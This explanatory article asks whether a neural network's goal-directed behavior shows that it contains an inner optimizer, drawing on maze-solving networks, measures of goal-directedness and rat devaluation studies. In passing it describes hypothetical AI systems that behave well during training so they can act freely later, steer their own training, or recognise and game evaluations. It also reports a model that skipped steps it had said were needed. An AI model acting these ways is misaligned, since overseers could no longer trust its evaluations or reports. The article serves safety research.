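# Inferring an inner optimizer from a neural network's goal-directed behavior

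## What the inference is and the terms it uses

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, and a training algorithm, not a programmer, sets those numbers. Some trained networks show goal-directed behavior, meaning that an observer can predict what they do by assuming that they are trying to bring about some outcome. They win games, complete tasks on a computer, and get around obstacles that never came up in training. Observers often conclude that such a network stores a goal internally and compares options to find a way of reaching it. AI safety researchers call a network that does this a *mesa-optimizer* or *inner optimizer*, and several well-known arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that training can produce one. Researchers disagree about whether goal-directed behavior is enough to show that a network is an inner optimizer.

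### A network that finds cheese

The usual small example is a simulated mouse in a maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to steer the mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for the task to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who also helped coin the term mesa-optimizer. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of one of these networks, and their description of it provides most of the terms needed for this subject.

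At each step, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze and assigns a probability to each of the mouse's five actions: up, down, left, right, or staying put. The network's *policy* is the rule that leads from picture to action. About 3.5 million numbers determine that rule. Most of them are *weights*, which set how strongly one part of the network affects another and don't change after training. *Activations* are the intermediate values that the network computes anew from each picture. At one point about halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16.

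The *training objective* is the quantity that the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase, in this case reward. Reaching the cheese gave a reward of 10 and ended the run. Training lasted 200 million steps across 100,000 different mazes. The reward was an input to the algorithm but never appeared in the picture the network received, so the network didn't need to represent reward. It only needed weights that got the mouse to the cheese.

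During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. Afterwards, the researchers placed it anywhere in the maze. Such a change between training situations and later ones is called a *distribution shift*. Mini and colleagues looked at some 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them, and in many of the others it headed for the corner. A related network had been trained only with cheese in the corner square itself. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, that network still steered the mouse to the corner. Both networks had performed competently in their training mazes. "It pursues the cheese" and "it pursues the top-right corner" described their behavior there about equally well, because the training mazes gave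 no way to tell the two apart.

### From the behavior to the inside

The inference is easiest to state for an idealized network that gets a mouse to the cheese in a maze, wherever the cheese is. The mouse reaches the cheese even in mazes the network has never processed, and if a corridor is blocked, it takes another route. The shortest accurate description of this behavior is that the network pursues the cheese. The inference is that something in the network must therefore represent the cheese as the goal, and something must search for a route to it.

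The inference has a gap because its premise is about what the network does and its conclusion is about how the network does it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), who also use a mouse and cheese as their running example in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, observe that cheese-seeking can look the same in two systems that implement it in radically different ways. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. One network might plan several routes and choose the shortest. Another might have learned many local rules, each linking an arrangement of walls and cheese to a turn, that together nearly always lead to the cheese.

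"There is an optimizer in there" also has three possible meanings, and people discussing the subject switch between them without saying so.

It can mean that the network as a whole carries out a search. To turn a picture into an action, the network generates or compares candidate routes and selects among them by some criterion. This leaves open where in the network the search happens, and every layer might do a little of it.

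It can mean that the network contains an *explicit goal representation*, an internal state that represents the goal and that the network uses to choose actions. The state has to function as a goal in that choice, so that changing it would send the mouse somewhere else. Registering where the cheese is isn't enough, because any network that gets to the cheese by sight also has to register the walls, and nobody thinks the walls are its goal. The content of the state doesn't have to match the observer's word for the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow, and they conclude that an agent's internals need not encode its goal completely. Langosco and colleagues found a similar case in a real network, which they trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a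 red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time.

Or it can mean that part of the network is itself an agent, with its own goal, some information about its surroundings, and enough influence over the other components to achieve that goal.

Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A satellite navigation program stores a destination and searches for a route to it, but no component of the program is an agent. A network could hold the position of the cheese in its activations and move the mouse toward it without comparing routes. The claim about an inner agent is the most ambitious, and evidence that a network searches or represents a goal does not establish it.

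### The fallacy of division

One way such an inference can go wrong is the fallacy of division, the mistake of concluding that a part has a property merely because the whole has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry gives the example of an excellent investigative team, whose members need not all be excellent researchers because some essential members may do administrative or supporting work.

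"The network pursues the cheese, so some part of it pursues the cheese" has much the same form as the bad inference that every member of an excellent team must be excellent. Its conclusion is more modest, since it needs only a single part rather than every part, but it is no better supported. A team can be excellent because of how its members divide the work, even if none of them would stand out alone.

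Inferring an inner agent is therefore a clear case of division if the only reason to believe in it is that the whole network behaves like an agent. Inferring a goal representation is a case of division when the claim is about a specific part of the network, for instance that a particular layer or handful of activations must hold the goal because the network is directed at the cheese. Someone who claims only that the network as a whole represents the goal, perhaps in a pattern spread over thousands of activations, is not attributing a property of the whole to a part.

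Inferring from a network's goal-directed behavior that the network searches goes from the behavior of the whole network to the mechanism of the whole network. This is not the fallacy of division, which assumes that a part has a property because the whole does. The inference may still be a bad one, because another mechanism could have produced the same behavior. If researchers went through a network component by component and found nothing that resembled an agent, they would have answered the claim that it contains an inner agent, but the network as a whole might still search. Concluding from the parts alone that it does not search would be the reverse error, the fallacy of composition.

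A fallacious argument can have a true conclusion. Many excellent teams do consist of excellent researchers, and some networks may contain a part that qualifies as an agent. To find out whether a particular network does, one has to examine its internals or make an argument about what training tends to produce.

### Where "mesa-optimizer" comes from

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the training algorithm the base optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of the weights for ones that score well on the training objective. They suggested that this search sometimes finds a network that does some optimizing itself, for example by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the plan with the best predicted outcome. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. They chose "mesa" as the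 opposite of "meta" because a meta-optimizer sits a level above the base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer a level below. They define an optimizer as a system that searches using an objective it explicitly represents, so whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and not on its input-output behavior.

The mesa-objective, or *inner objective*, is the criterion that the network uses in its own search. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished it from the *behavioral objective*, which is what the system appears to pursue, judging by its behavior alone. A network can have a behavioral objective without having an inner one. No programmer chooses the inner objective, because training keeps whatever scores well. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that an inner objective has to agree with the training objective only on the training data. In the maze, "reach the corner"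 would have scored well in training. Both works illustrate the point with evolution, which selected human beings for leaving offspring and produced people who use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues offered this as an evocative analogy and did not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" cautions that a mesa-optimizer is a neural network that implements an optimization process, "not some emergent subagent inside that neural network". The paper proposed the term as a replacement for "optimization daemons", partly because the older phrase made people think of something humanlike. The original claim is that the network as a whole performs a search guided by an objective it represents. Accusing this claim of the fallacy of division, which is the mistake of assuming that a part has the properties of the whole, misreads it because it doesn't involve an inner agent.

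Hubinger and colleagues based their argument for an inner optimizer on the conditions of training, not on behavior. In one of their examples, writing down every turn through a long and complicated maze takes a lot of space, while a general procedure for solving mazes is fairly short. A training process that favors compact solutions might therefore arrive at the general procedure, even if it had only worked with that one maze. This is a reason to think search could appear, but its strength depends on how far real training favors compactness.

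Usage still varies despite the warning. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* discusses the idea that a model might steer its own training, and calls "some kind of agent embedded inside a larger network" the most intuitive framing. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that a system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. They interpret most of these as describing a subroutine that hijacks the system for its own ends. One, which they take from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from the premise that a system able to simulate human planning must have the ability to plan somewhere within it. In this argument, the planning subroutine then discovers that controlling humans would serve its ends, and takes control. Cohen and Hutter reply that a subroutine which outputs a plan has not carried it out, and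 that the argument gives no reason to think any other part of the system would.

They restate an argument by Hubinger and colleagues in the same terms, with a "subagent" that behaves well in training so that it can act freely later. They answer in part that, during training, such a subagent only approves the output of another part, which does the imitating. A rock could do that job, they say, so training would erode the subagent or put its weights to better use. This is a good objection to an idle component, but it is less clear whether it applies to a network whose search and useful work are the same computation, which is closer to what the 2019 definition describes.

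Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, use the term in another sense, for the hypothesis that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, runs a small learning procedure as it reads a sequence. The procedure fits a simple model to what has come so far and uses it to predict what comes next. That is optimization inside a network, but it has little to do with pursuing an outcome in the world. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, and propose that a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is a mesa-optimizer that does act. They say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

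### What depends on the answer

Tests show how a system behaves only in the situations someone thought to test. Mini and colleagues studied their maze network because they thought that knowing a system's goals would help predict its behavior in new situations. Suppose a maze contains a lever that opens a shortcut. A network that searches for routes to the cheese, and can predict what the lever does, should use it the first time, while a network that runs on local rules will probably go past it. The ability to search is a liability if the inner objective is wrong, because the network will then find good routes to the corner instead of the cheese. Hubinger and colleagues expected that, under distribution shift, an inner optimizer would follow its inner objective more reliably than the training objective, because it computes its actions directly from the inner one. Engineers also need to know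 whether one part of the network holds the goal, because they could then in principle find that part, read it and change it. There may be no such part if the pursuit of the goal is spread across the whole network.

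## Goal-directedness defined by behavior

The inference to an inner optimizer starts from the premise that a network is goal-directed, but researchers have defined "goal-directed" in quite different ways. The definitions range from the loosest, under which an observer need only be able to usefully predict the system by assigning it a goal, to the strictest, under which the system must give up an action once the action's outcome is no longer worth having. An observer can generally infer more about the inside of a system that meets a stricter definition, though often less than one might hope.

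### Treating a system as if it had a goal

The loosest behavioral notion of goal-directedness is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*. An observer who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People often do this with chess programs. Someone who has never seen the code can predict that a strong program will take an undefended queen.

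Dennett holds that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system does. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that several such attributions can be equally valid, as long as each predicts well in its own context. In training, "it pursues the cheese" and "it pursues the top-right corner" both predicted the maze network's behavior well.

The intentional stance therefore supports no conclusion about a system's internals. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a post on an AI safety forum, repeats an example from the safety researcher Rohin Shah about two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One works through the possible continuations of the game and picks the best move, while the other looks up its move in a table with an entry for every position. Both play the same moves, so an observer who takes the intentional stance predicts them equally well, even though only the first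 program searches.

A system affects the world only through its behavior, so a purely behavioral definition of goal-directedness could be enough for predicting harm if the observer knew what the system would do in every possible situation. But observers see only a sample of its behavior, and two systems that agree on the sample can behave differently later.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behavior and looks for a reward that would make that behavior a good choice, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behavior that earns it. Hubinger and colleagues describe the behavioral objective as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. The recovered reward summarizes the behavior, and the system need not store anything like it.

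### Why every behavior maximizes something

A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how desirable it is. For any sequence of actions, one can define a utility function that equals 1 if a system performs exactly that sequence and 0 if it does anything else. A system that performs the sequence maximizes this function. Such a function exists for a mouse, for a robot that only twitches, and for objects that do nothing. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, whose behavioral objective is to behave like a bottle cap.

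A bottle cap maximizes some utility function, but saying so is useless because nobody can write that function down without already knowing everything the cap does. If "goal-directed" only means "maximizes some utility function", the cap is goal-directed, yet nobody concludes that it represents its goal. A useful definition has to exclude some behavior, and this one is too broad to justify inferring an inner optimizer from goal-directedness alone.

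A behavioral definition of goal-directedness can penalize complicated goals. A utility function that lists every action is as long as the behavior it describes, while "reach the cheese" is short and describes behavior in thousands of mazes. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to calculate the probability that a moving system is an "agent" with a goal rather than a "device" that follows a mechanical rule. Their method rated a path that ran in circles as device-like and a path that went straight to a particular area as agent-like.

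MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead restrict what a goal can be about. Researchers can define utility over outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leave out the mouse's own actions. That removes "do exactly what I do" from the candidate goals. But the measure is not very informative about a language model if the candidate outcome is the model's own text, since any deterministic system is perfectly directed at its own output.

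### How much a goal helps prediction

MacDermott and colleagues then turn Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start with a candidate utility function. A system could pursue that goal well or badly, so for each level of success they construct the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. MEG is how much better the most predictive of these policies does at predicting the system's actions than guessing uniformly among the available actions.

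In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step in a known environment, the model policies differ only in a number called β. At β = 0 the model policy acts at random. As β grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably, and at negative values it favors the worst. The measure can then be written as:

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log πβ(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

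Here π is the policy under study, πβ is the model policy, a is the action the system takes in situation s, and n is the number of actions available. The sum runs over all of the system's decisions, and E is the average over the situations and actions that π produces.

Suppose a mouse makes a single move, left or right, and the cheese is equally often on either side. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The mouse goes toward the cheese 90 percent of the time. The model policy that predicts it best also goes toward the cheese 90 percent of the time, which happens when β is about 1.1. The average logarithm of the probability this model assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The difference is about 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits.

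MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time and scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit. A mouse that always turns left scores zero, because it finds the cheese half the time and no value of β predicts its behavior better than guessing.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the behavior provides for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. A mouse that makes ten such choices at the same rate of success scores 5.3 bits, because its behavior provides ten times as much evidence. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90 percent of the time also scores 0.53 bits, since steady avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than steady pursuit. They mention that one could give avoidance a negative score.

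They also tested the measure on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal in one corner without being blown off a cliff. The agent's score fell as they mixed more random moves into its behavior. In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four and measured the best possible policy each time. Its score for the actual reward fell, because more policies reach an easier goal by luck. But when they used whichever utility function best fit the policy, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behavior fit the goal of reaching those squares better than it fit the reward that had produced it.

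A theorem in the same paper shows another limit on inferring goals from behavior. If a system can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. For example, an agent that is goal-directed about next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow. This helps researchers detect goal pursuit early, but it makes the inner objective hard to identify, because the score can't distinguish what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means.

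The biggest limitation of this score for inferring an inner optimizer, though, is that it compares the mouse's behavior with random choice. A mouse that plans and a mouse that follows local rules both score 0.53 bits if they reach the cheese 90 percent of the time in the two-way choice. The score is evidence that the mouse doesn't move at random, which both sides of the dispute about inner optimizers already accept.

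MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The score depends on the situations a system encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different places. It can also change under distribution shift. They suggest that examining a network's internals might eventually identify its goals more robustly, but in 2024 they considered that research too new to replace behavioral methods.

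### Separating effort from ability

A weak chess player may be trying just as hard to win as a strong one. Measures based on success confuse the two, and Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate them. They define goal-directedness as a system's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal" and measure it with a ratio:

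GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its capabilities allow − random performance)

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of what it can do, and 0 means it does no better than chance. In an example with invented results, a language model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower from five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimeters on average. If the model measures blocks well enough to average 17 centimeters, but its towers average 16, it scores 0.5. A model that is worse at measuring and could average only 16 scores 1 if its towers do average 16.

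The difficult part is finding out what a system is capable of. Everitt and colleagues tested the component skills separately. In their simulated block world, a model can measure a block's height, with a random error of around 10 percent, so measuring several times helps. They first asked each model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. Then they simulated 10,000 towers built by someone who made estimation errors of that size, and compared these with the towers the model had actually built. In other tasks, the model had to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

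Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was a step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and carried on without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which the team took as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. The results are better evidence that the method works than of how today's agents behave, because all eight models are now old and the team could not systematically evaluate reasoning models, which kept making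 up the environment's replies.

The method assumes that the models use their full ability on the small tasks. If a model underperformed there too, it would look less capable than it is, and its score on the large task would be too high. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how well a model pursued the goal in the prompt. Training may have taught the model to keep its answers short, which would compete with measuring carefully. A low score can therefore mean that a system is pursuing several goals rather than that it pursues goals poorly.

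A gap between ability and use shows that the network has a skill it doesn't always apply. A score of 1 gives little information about the network's internal mechanism, because the subtasks measure what a system can achieve by any means. A bundle of heuristics that performs as well on the full task as on the subtasks also scores 1.

### Being near the best for many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do not test a policy against one particular goal. They start from the idea that a goal-directed policy should be close to the best possible policy for many different rewards. To make this precise, they imagine two ways of producing a policy. The first is to pick one at random from all possible policies. The second is to draw a reward function at random and then find a policy that is optimal for it, or nearly so. The score is a ratio:

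G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

In a world with ten situations and four possible actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ policies, a little over a million. If one in every thousand random rewards produces a particular policy, that policy scores about 1,000. Xu and Rivera also use a version in which only some events carry any reward. They expect these sparse rewards to favor policies that look several steps ahead. Sparse rewards are also simpler to specify, which helps with the triviality problem.

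Nobody can list every reward function, so they estimate the ratio with a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. They train it on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If it assigns a policy a probability of 0.9 of having come from a reward function, the policy scores 0.9/0.1, or 9. In 10,000 small random worlds, the most useful clue was whether a policy tended to stay where it was. High-scoring policies stayed put less and moved to places from which they could reach more other places, a pattern that earlier theoretical work had connected with seeking power.

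A policy can score high without choosing its actions by their consequences. Xu and Rivera think a high-scoring policy would probably have to choose them that way, but their own toy worlds are a counterexample. In those worlds, a policy is a list with one action for each situation. An algorithm searched for the best list, but the list itself contains no search, however high it scores. A high score is evidence of optimization somewhere in the policy's history. Everyone already accepts this about a trained network, because training is an optimization process.

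They also tried to extend the idea to a language model, Llama 2 7B. They trained some copies on every token of the example texts and others on only one or ten tokens per text, and showed that a classifier could use the copies' activations to distinguish the two groups. This tests the models' internals, and it is debatable whether learning from a sparse signal has much to do with pursuing a goal.

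### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such method measures goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are variations on the mouse from MacDermott and colleagues.

In one variation there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, without some qualification, the behavioral definition makes every agent goal-directed toward everything it can't influence. But MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviors tie for most goal-directed. This answer treats the score as a ranking. If the score is instead an amount of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, then a score of zero means the behavior provides no evidence of a goal,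 and Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion doesn't follow.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the theorem covers this case, because the mouse's choices do lead to different states, even if they are equally good. The formula still gives zero, because when every action has the same expected utility, the model policy chooses at random at any value of β and predicts no better than guessing. The result changes only if the researcher counts falling in from the left and falling in from the right as different outcomes and allows the mouse to prefer one. A mouse that always goes left then gets the maximum score. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how the researcher describes the world, and MacDermott and colleagues list this among the limitations of their measure.

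Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the method of Everitt and colleagues could help with such cases, including a stone that supposedly craves cheese, because it accounts for an agent's capabilities. But the best a stone can do is the same as what it would do at random, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The stone's score is therefore undefined, which is arguably the right result but does little to solve the problem.

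Their objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want the cheese now, want to have it for later, or just want to stop being hungry. In general, they ask how one could distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that pursues the same goal with an extra condition. An experimenter can settle some of these questions by swapping the cheese for another piece, just as Langosco and colleagues moved it away from the corner. But every experiment leaves other conditions untested, so a network's behavior is always consistent with several goals that fit all the tests so far. Even if the network does represent one of these goals, its behavior alone doesn't determine which.

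A more technical problem arises when two mice share the grid. If they compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the other's move depends on its expectations in turn. The models behind the measure assume a single agent whose surroundings don't respond in this way, and the game-theoretic methods that drop this assumption quickly require too much computation. A researcher can avoid the problem by holding one mouse's policy fixed and treating that mouse as part of the environment. This is reasonable for describing how the other mouse behaves against a particular rival, but less so if both keep adapting.

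Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a modeling framework fits a system, not a property that the system has by itself. This does not make the scores arbitrary. Once a researcher has chosen the goal, the possible outcomes and the situations, whether a mouse scores 0.53 bits is a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers make their assumptions explicit. But their conclusion weakens the inference to internals, because a good fit between a mouse and a model with a goal in it does not show that the mouse has a goal in it.

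### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists who study animal learning faced a similar problem long before AI researchers did. A hungry rat might press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because earlier food rewards strengthened a tendency to press whenever it is in the box with the lever. Both explanations predict the same behavior while the food stays desirable, so experimenters made the food undesirable to tell them apart.

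*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported the first experiment to produce the effect with poisoning. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. A comparison group received the pellets and the injection separately. The first group learned to eat fewer pellets. When all the rats could press the lever again, but without receiving pellets, those that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less.

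The final test must withhold the pellets, because otherwise the rats could learn from experience that pressing now leads to something nasty. To press less without that experience, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are bad. *Stimulus control of habits* found that rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed as much as other rats while no pellets came, and pressed less than the others only once the experimenters delivered pellets again.

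Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it declines in this test and a *habit* if it doesn't. This definition is much narrower than the one AI researchers usually use. Under it, a habit can get an animal to its food every day for years without counting as goal-directed.

Balleine and colleagues used the same method to study a sequence of two actions. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, to get a drink. The drink was water until the last 30-minute session, when it was sugar solution. Eight rats received the lithium chloride immediately after that session. The other eight received it six hours later, which is too late to reduce the value of the sugar. Before the injections, the groups had performed almost identically, at 5.8 and 5.5 first actions per minute and 6.9 and 6.5 second actions. The next day, all the rats had 30 minutes with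 the chain and the lever but received no reward. The rats that had been ill right after the sugar performed the second action far less than the others did (F(1,14) = 11.9, well beyond what chance would explain). The groups did not differ reliably on the first action.

By the usual criterion, the first action was a habit and the second was goal-directed, but a further experiment makes that doubtful. All the rats became ill right after the sugar session, and half of them tasted the sugar again before the test. Those rats did cut back on the first action. It seems they had to taste the sugar and find that they no longer liked it before the change could affect an action so far from the reward. Balleine and colleagues also think that a simpler process controls the last action in a sequence, with cues near the reward directly encouraging or discouraging approach. A single devaluation test can therefore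 miss an action's sensitivity to the value of its outcome, as it did with the first action. If they are right, it can also make an action look goal-directed when the rat did not consider what the action would bring, as may have happened with the second.

Practice can turn goal-directed actions into habits, but the amount of practice isn't the only factor. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that pressed a lever for food during a 30-second tone. They still passed the devaluation test after 66 training sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 rewards can be enough to create a habit when rats can press freely. Pressing became a habit when rats earned food during every tone, but stayed goal-directed when they earned it during only half of the tones. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention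 to their actions once the reward is predictable. Unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can make a habitual action goal-directed again. Since the same animal can perform the same action with or without regard to its goal, a network might also use a goal to choose actions in some situations and rely on heuristics in others.

Passing a devaluation test supports a stronger conclusion about internals than any of the measures above. The system must carry information about what its action leads to, and the present value of that outcome must influence whether it acts. This comes close to an explicit goal representation, but it doesn't establish that the system searches. A rat could pass without ever comparing plans if it had learned a link from the lever to the pellets and a tendency to hold back from whatever leads to something unpleasant. The test also doesn't show where in the system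 the information is.

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* connects this distinction with two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-based agent has a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, so it can re-evaluate an action as soon as the outcome changes in value. A model-free agent has only learned values or responses, so it changes only after it acts and gets a worse result than expected. A commenter on the post objected that some of the strongest game-playing networks came from model-free training and still seem goal-directed. Another example in the discussion was a program that gets out of mazes by always keeping its right hand on the wall. The program pursues the exit in the loose sense but fails the strict test, because it would keep doing so even if the exit had become worthless.

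Researchers can't easily give this test to the cheese-seeking maze network. Its weights are fixed and its only input is a picture of the maze, so they could only convey that cheese has lost its value by altering the network's activations directly. A language model is a better candidate because it can read about the change. Everitt and colleagues mention devaluation among the tests that psychologists use on people, but they used other methods in their own experiments. Their closest test compared two prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. The second prompt lowers the stated value of the outcome without retraining, but the model may just have learned from human writing that people put in less effort after a remark like that.

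A closer parallel to the rat experiments would give the agent the two pieces of information separately. An agent could learn during a task that a tool produces a certain resource, and later read a message that says the resource is now useless but doesn't mention the tool. If the agent stopped using the tool without first trying it again, it would have connected the action with the value of its outcome. Experimenters would need unfamiliar tools and resources, so that the agent couldn't rely on a response it had already learned for that case.

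Behavioral tests of language models also have a problem that tests of rats don't. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behavior becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with other objectives may find it useful to appear helpful. An agent that recognized a devaluation test could stop taking the worthless action because the testers wanted it to.

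## Goal-directedness defined by internal mechanism

The tic-tac-toe program that searches and the one that looks up its moves in a table get the same score on any behavioral measure, including the maximum-entropy one. Under a definition by mechanism, only the program that searches is an optimizer. This definition is harder to apply because someone has to look inside the system and decide what counts as a search and what counts as a goal.

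### The 2019 definition of an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer because it runs no search. Its designer searched through possible designs for one that would keep water in the bottle. Similarly, training optimizes image classifiers to make few errors, but the classifiers do not generally optimize anything themselves.

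"Search" covers more than comparing the items on a list. Hubinger and colleagues count both planning and learning algorithms as optimizers. A planner may list several routes and compare them, but gradient descent, the usual learning algorithm, has no list. It starts from one setting of the weights, works out which small change would improve the score, makes that change, and repeats.

Picking the highest of several numbers can't be enough to make a system an optimizer. A classifier does this when it computes a number for each label, such as "cat" or "dog", and outputs the label with the highest one. A reasonable distinction is what the numbers measure. A planner's score for a route rates what would happen if the system took it, whereas the classifier's number for "cat" is just its answer. Q-learning is close to the line, because a network estimates how much future reward each action will bring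 and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Hubinger and colleagues write that such a network might *learn* to search, so they evidently don't think that choosing the highest estimate already makes it an optimizer. Their example of a network that does optimize is TreeQN, a Q-learning agent designed to calculate its estimates by searching a tree of predicted future states.

The objective is whatever function ranks the candidates. The definition does not require this function to be about the outside world or to stay the same from one calculation to the next.

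"Explicitly represented" is the hardest part to define. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) quotes a definition from Dennett that requires a physical structure carrying the information, in the functionally relevant place in the system, and a mechanism in the system for reading it. Chandler notes that people generally don't want to count a neural network's connection weights as explicit representations. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh wanted a stricter test, under which information that takes time and resources to extract is not explicit. Chandler replies that once a system has extracted the information and used it, the information is explicit anyway.

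A chess program may rate positions with a few lines of code that add up the value of the pieces. The computer runs those lines as instructions, and the chess program does not read them as data. If "explicit" meant "stored as data", such a program would not qualify as an optimizer, even though it is a textbook example of a search program. The definition makes more sense if it only requires that some identifiable part of the computation do the scoring. Hubinger and colleagues say that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that this, together with the difficulty of interpreting neural networks, makes it hard to determine whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer.

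"Risks from Learned Optimization" is ultimately concerned with systems that optimize for a coherent but unsafe objective. It assumes that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. A footnote calls this assumption reasonable but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. A thermostat steadily pushes a room toward one temperature without comparing options, which suggests that search may not be necessary. A route finder suggests that search may not be sufficient either. It searches every time someone enters a destination, but if the destinations change every minute, its routes don't lead toward any one place.

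### Four criteria for a goal representation

One can ask for more or less evidence that a network has an explicit goal representation. The following criteria become more demanding as they go on:

1. An observer can read the goal from the network's activations.
2. Changing that state changes the behavior to match. If the state stands for the square with the cheese, and a researcher edits it to stand for another square, the mouse goes to the other square.
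3. The network predicts the outcomes of candidate actions or plans and compares them with the goal before it selects one.
4. A researcher can put a different goal in place of the old one, and the network's information about its surroundings and its method of search still work.

A satellite navigation program meets all of these, and a thermostat nearly does. Anyone can read the thermostat's setting, turning the dial changes what it does, and it works equally well at any setting. But it compares the setting only with the present temperature, not with the predicted results of different actions. A system can therefore have an easily replaced goal without doing any search.

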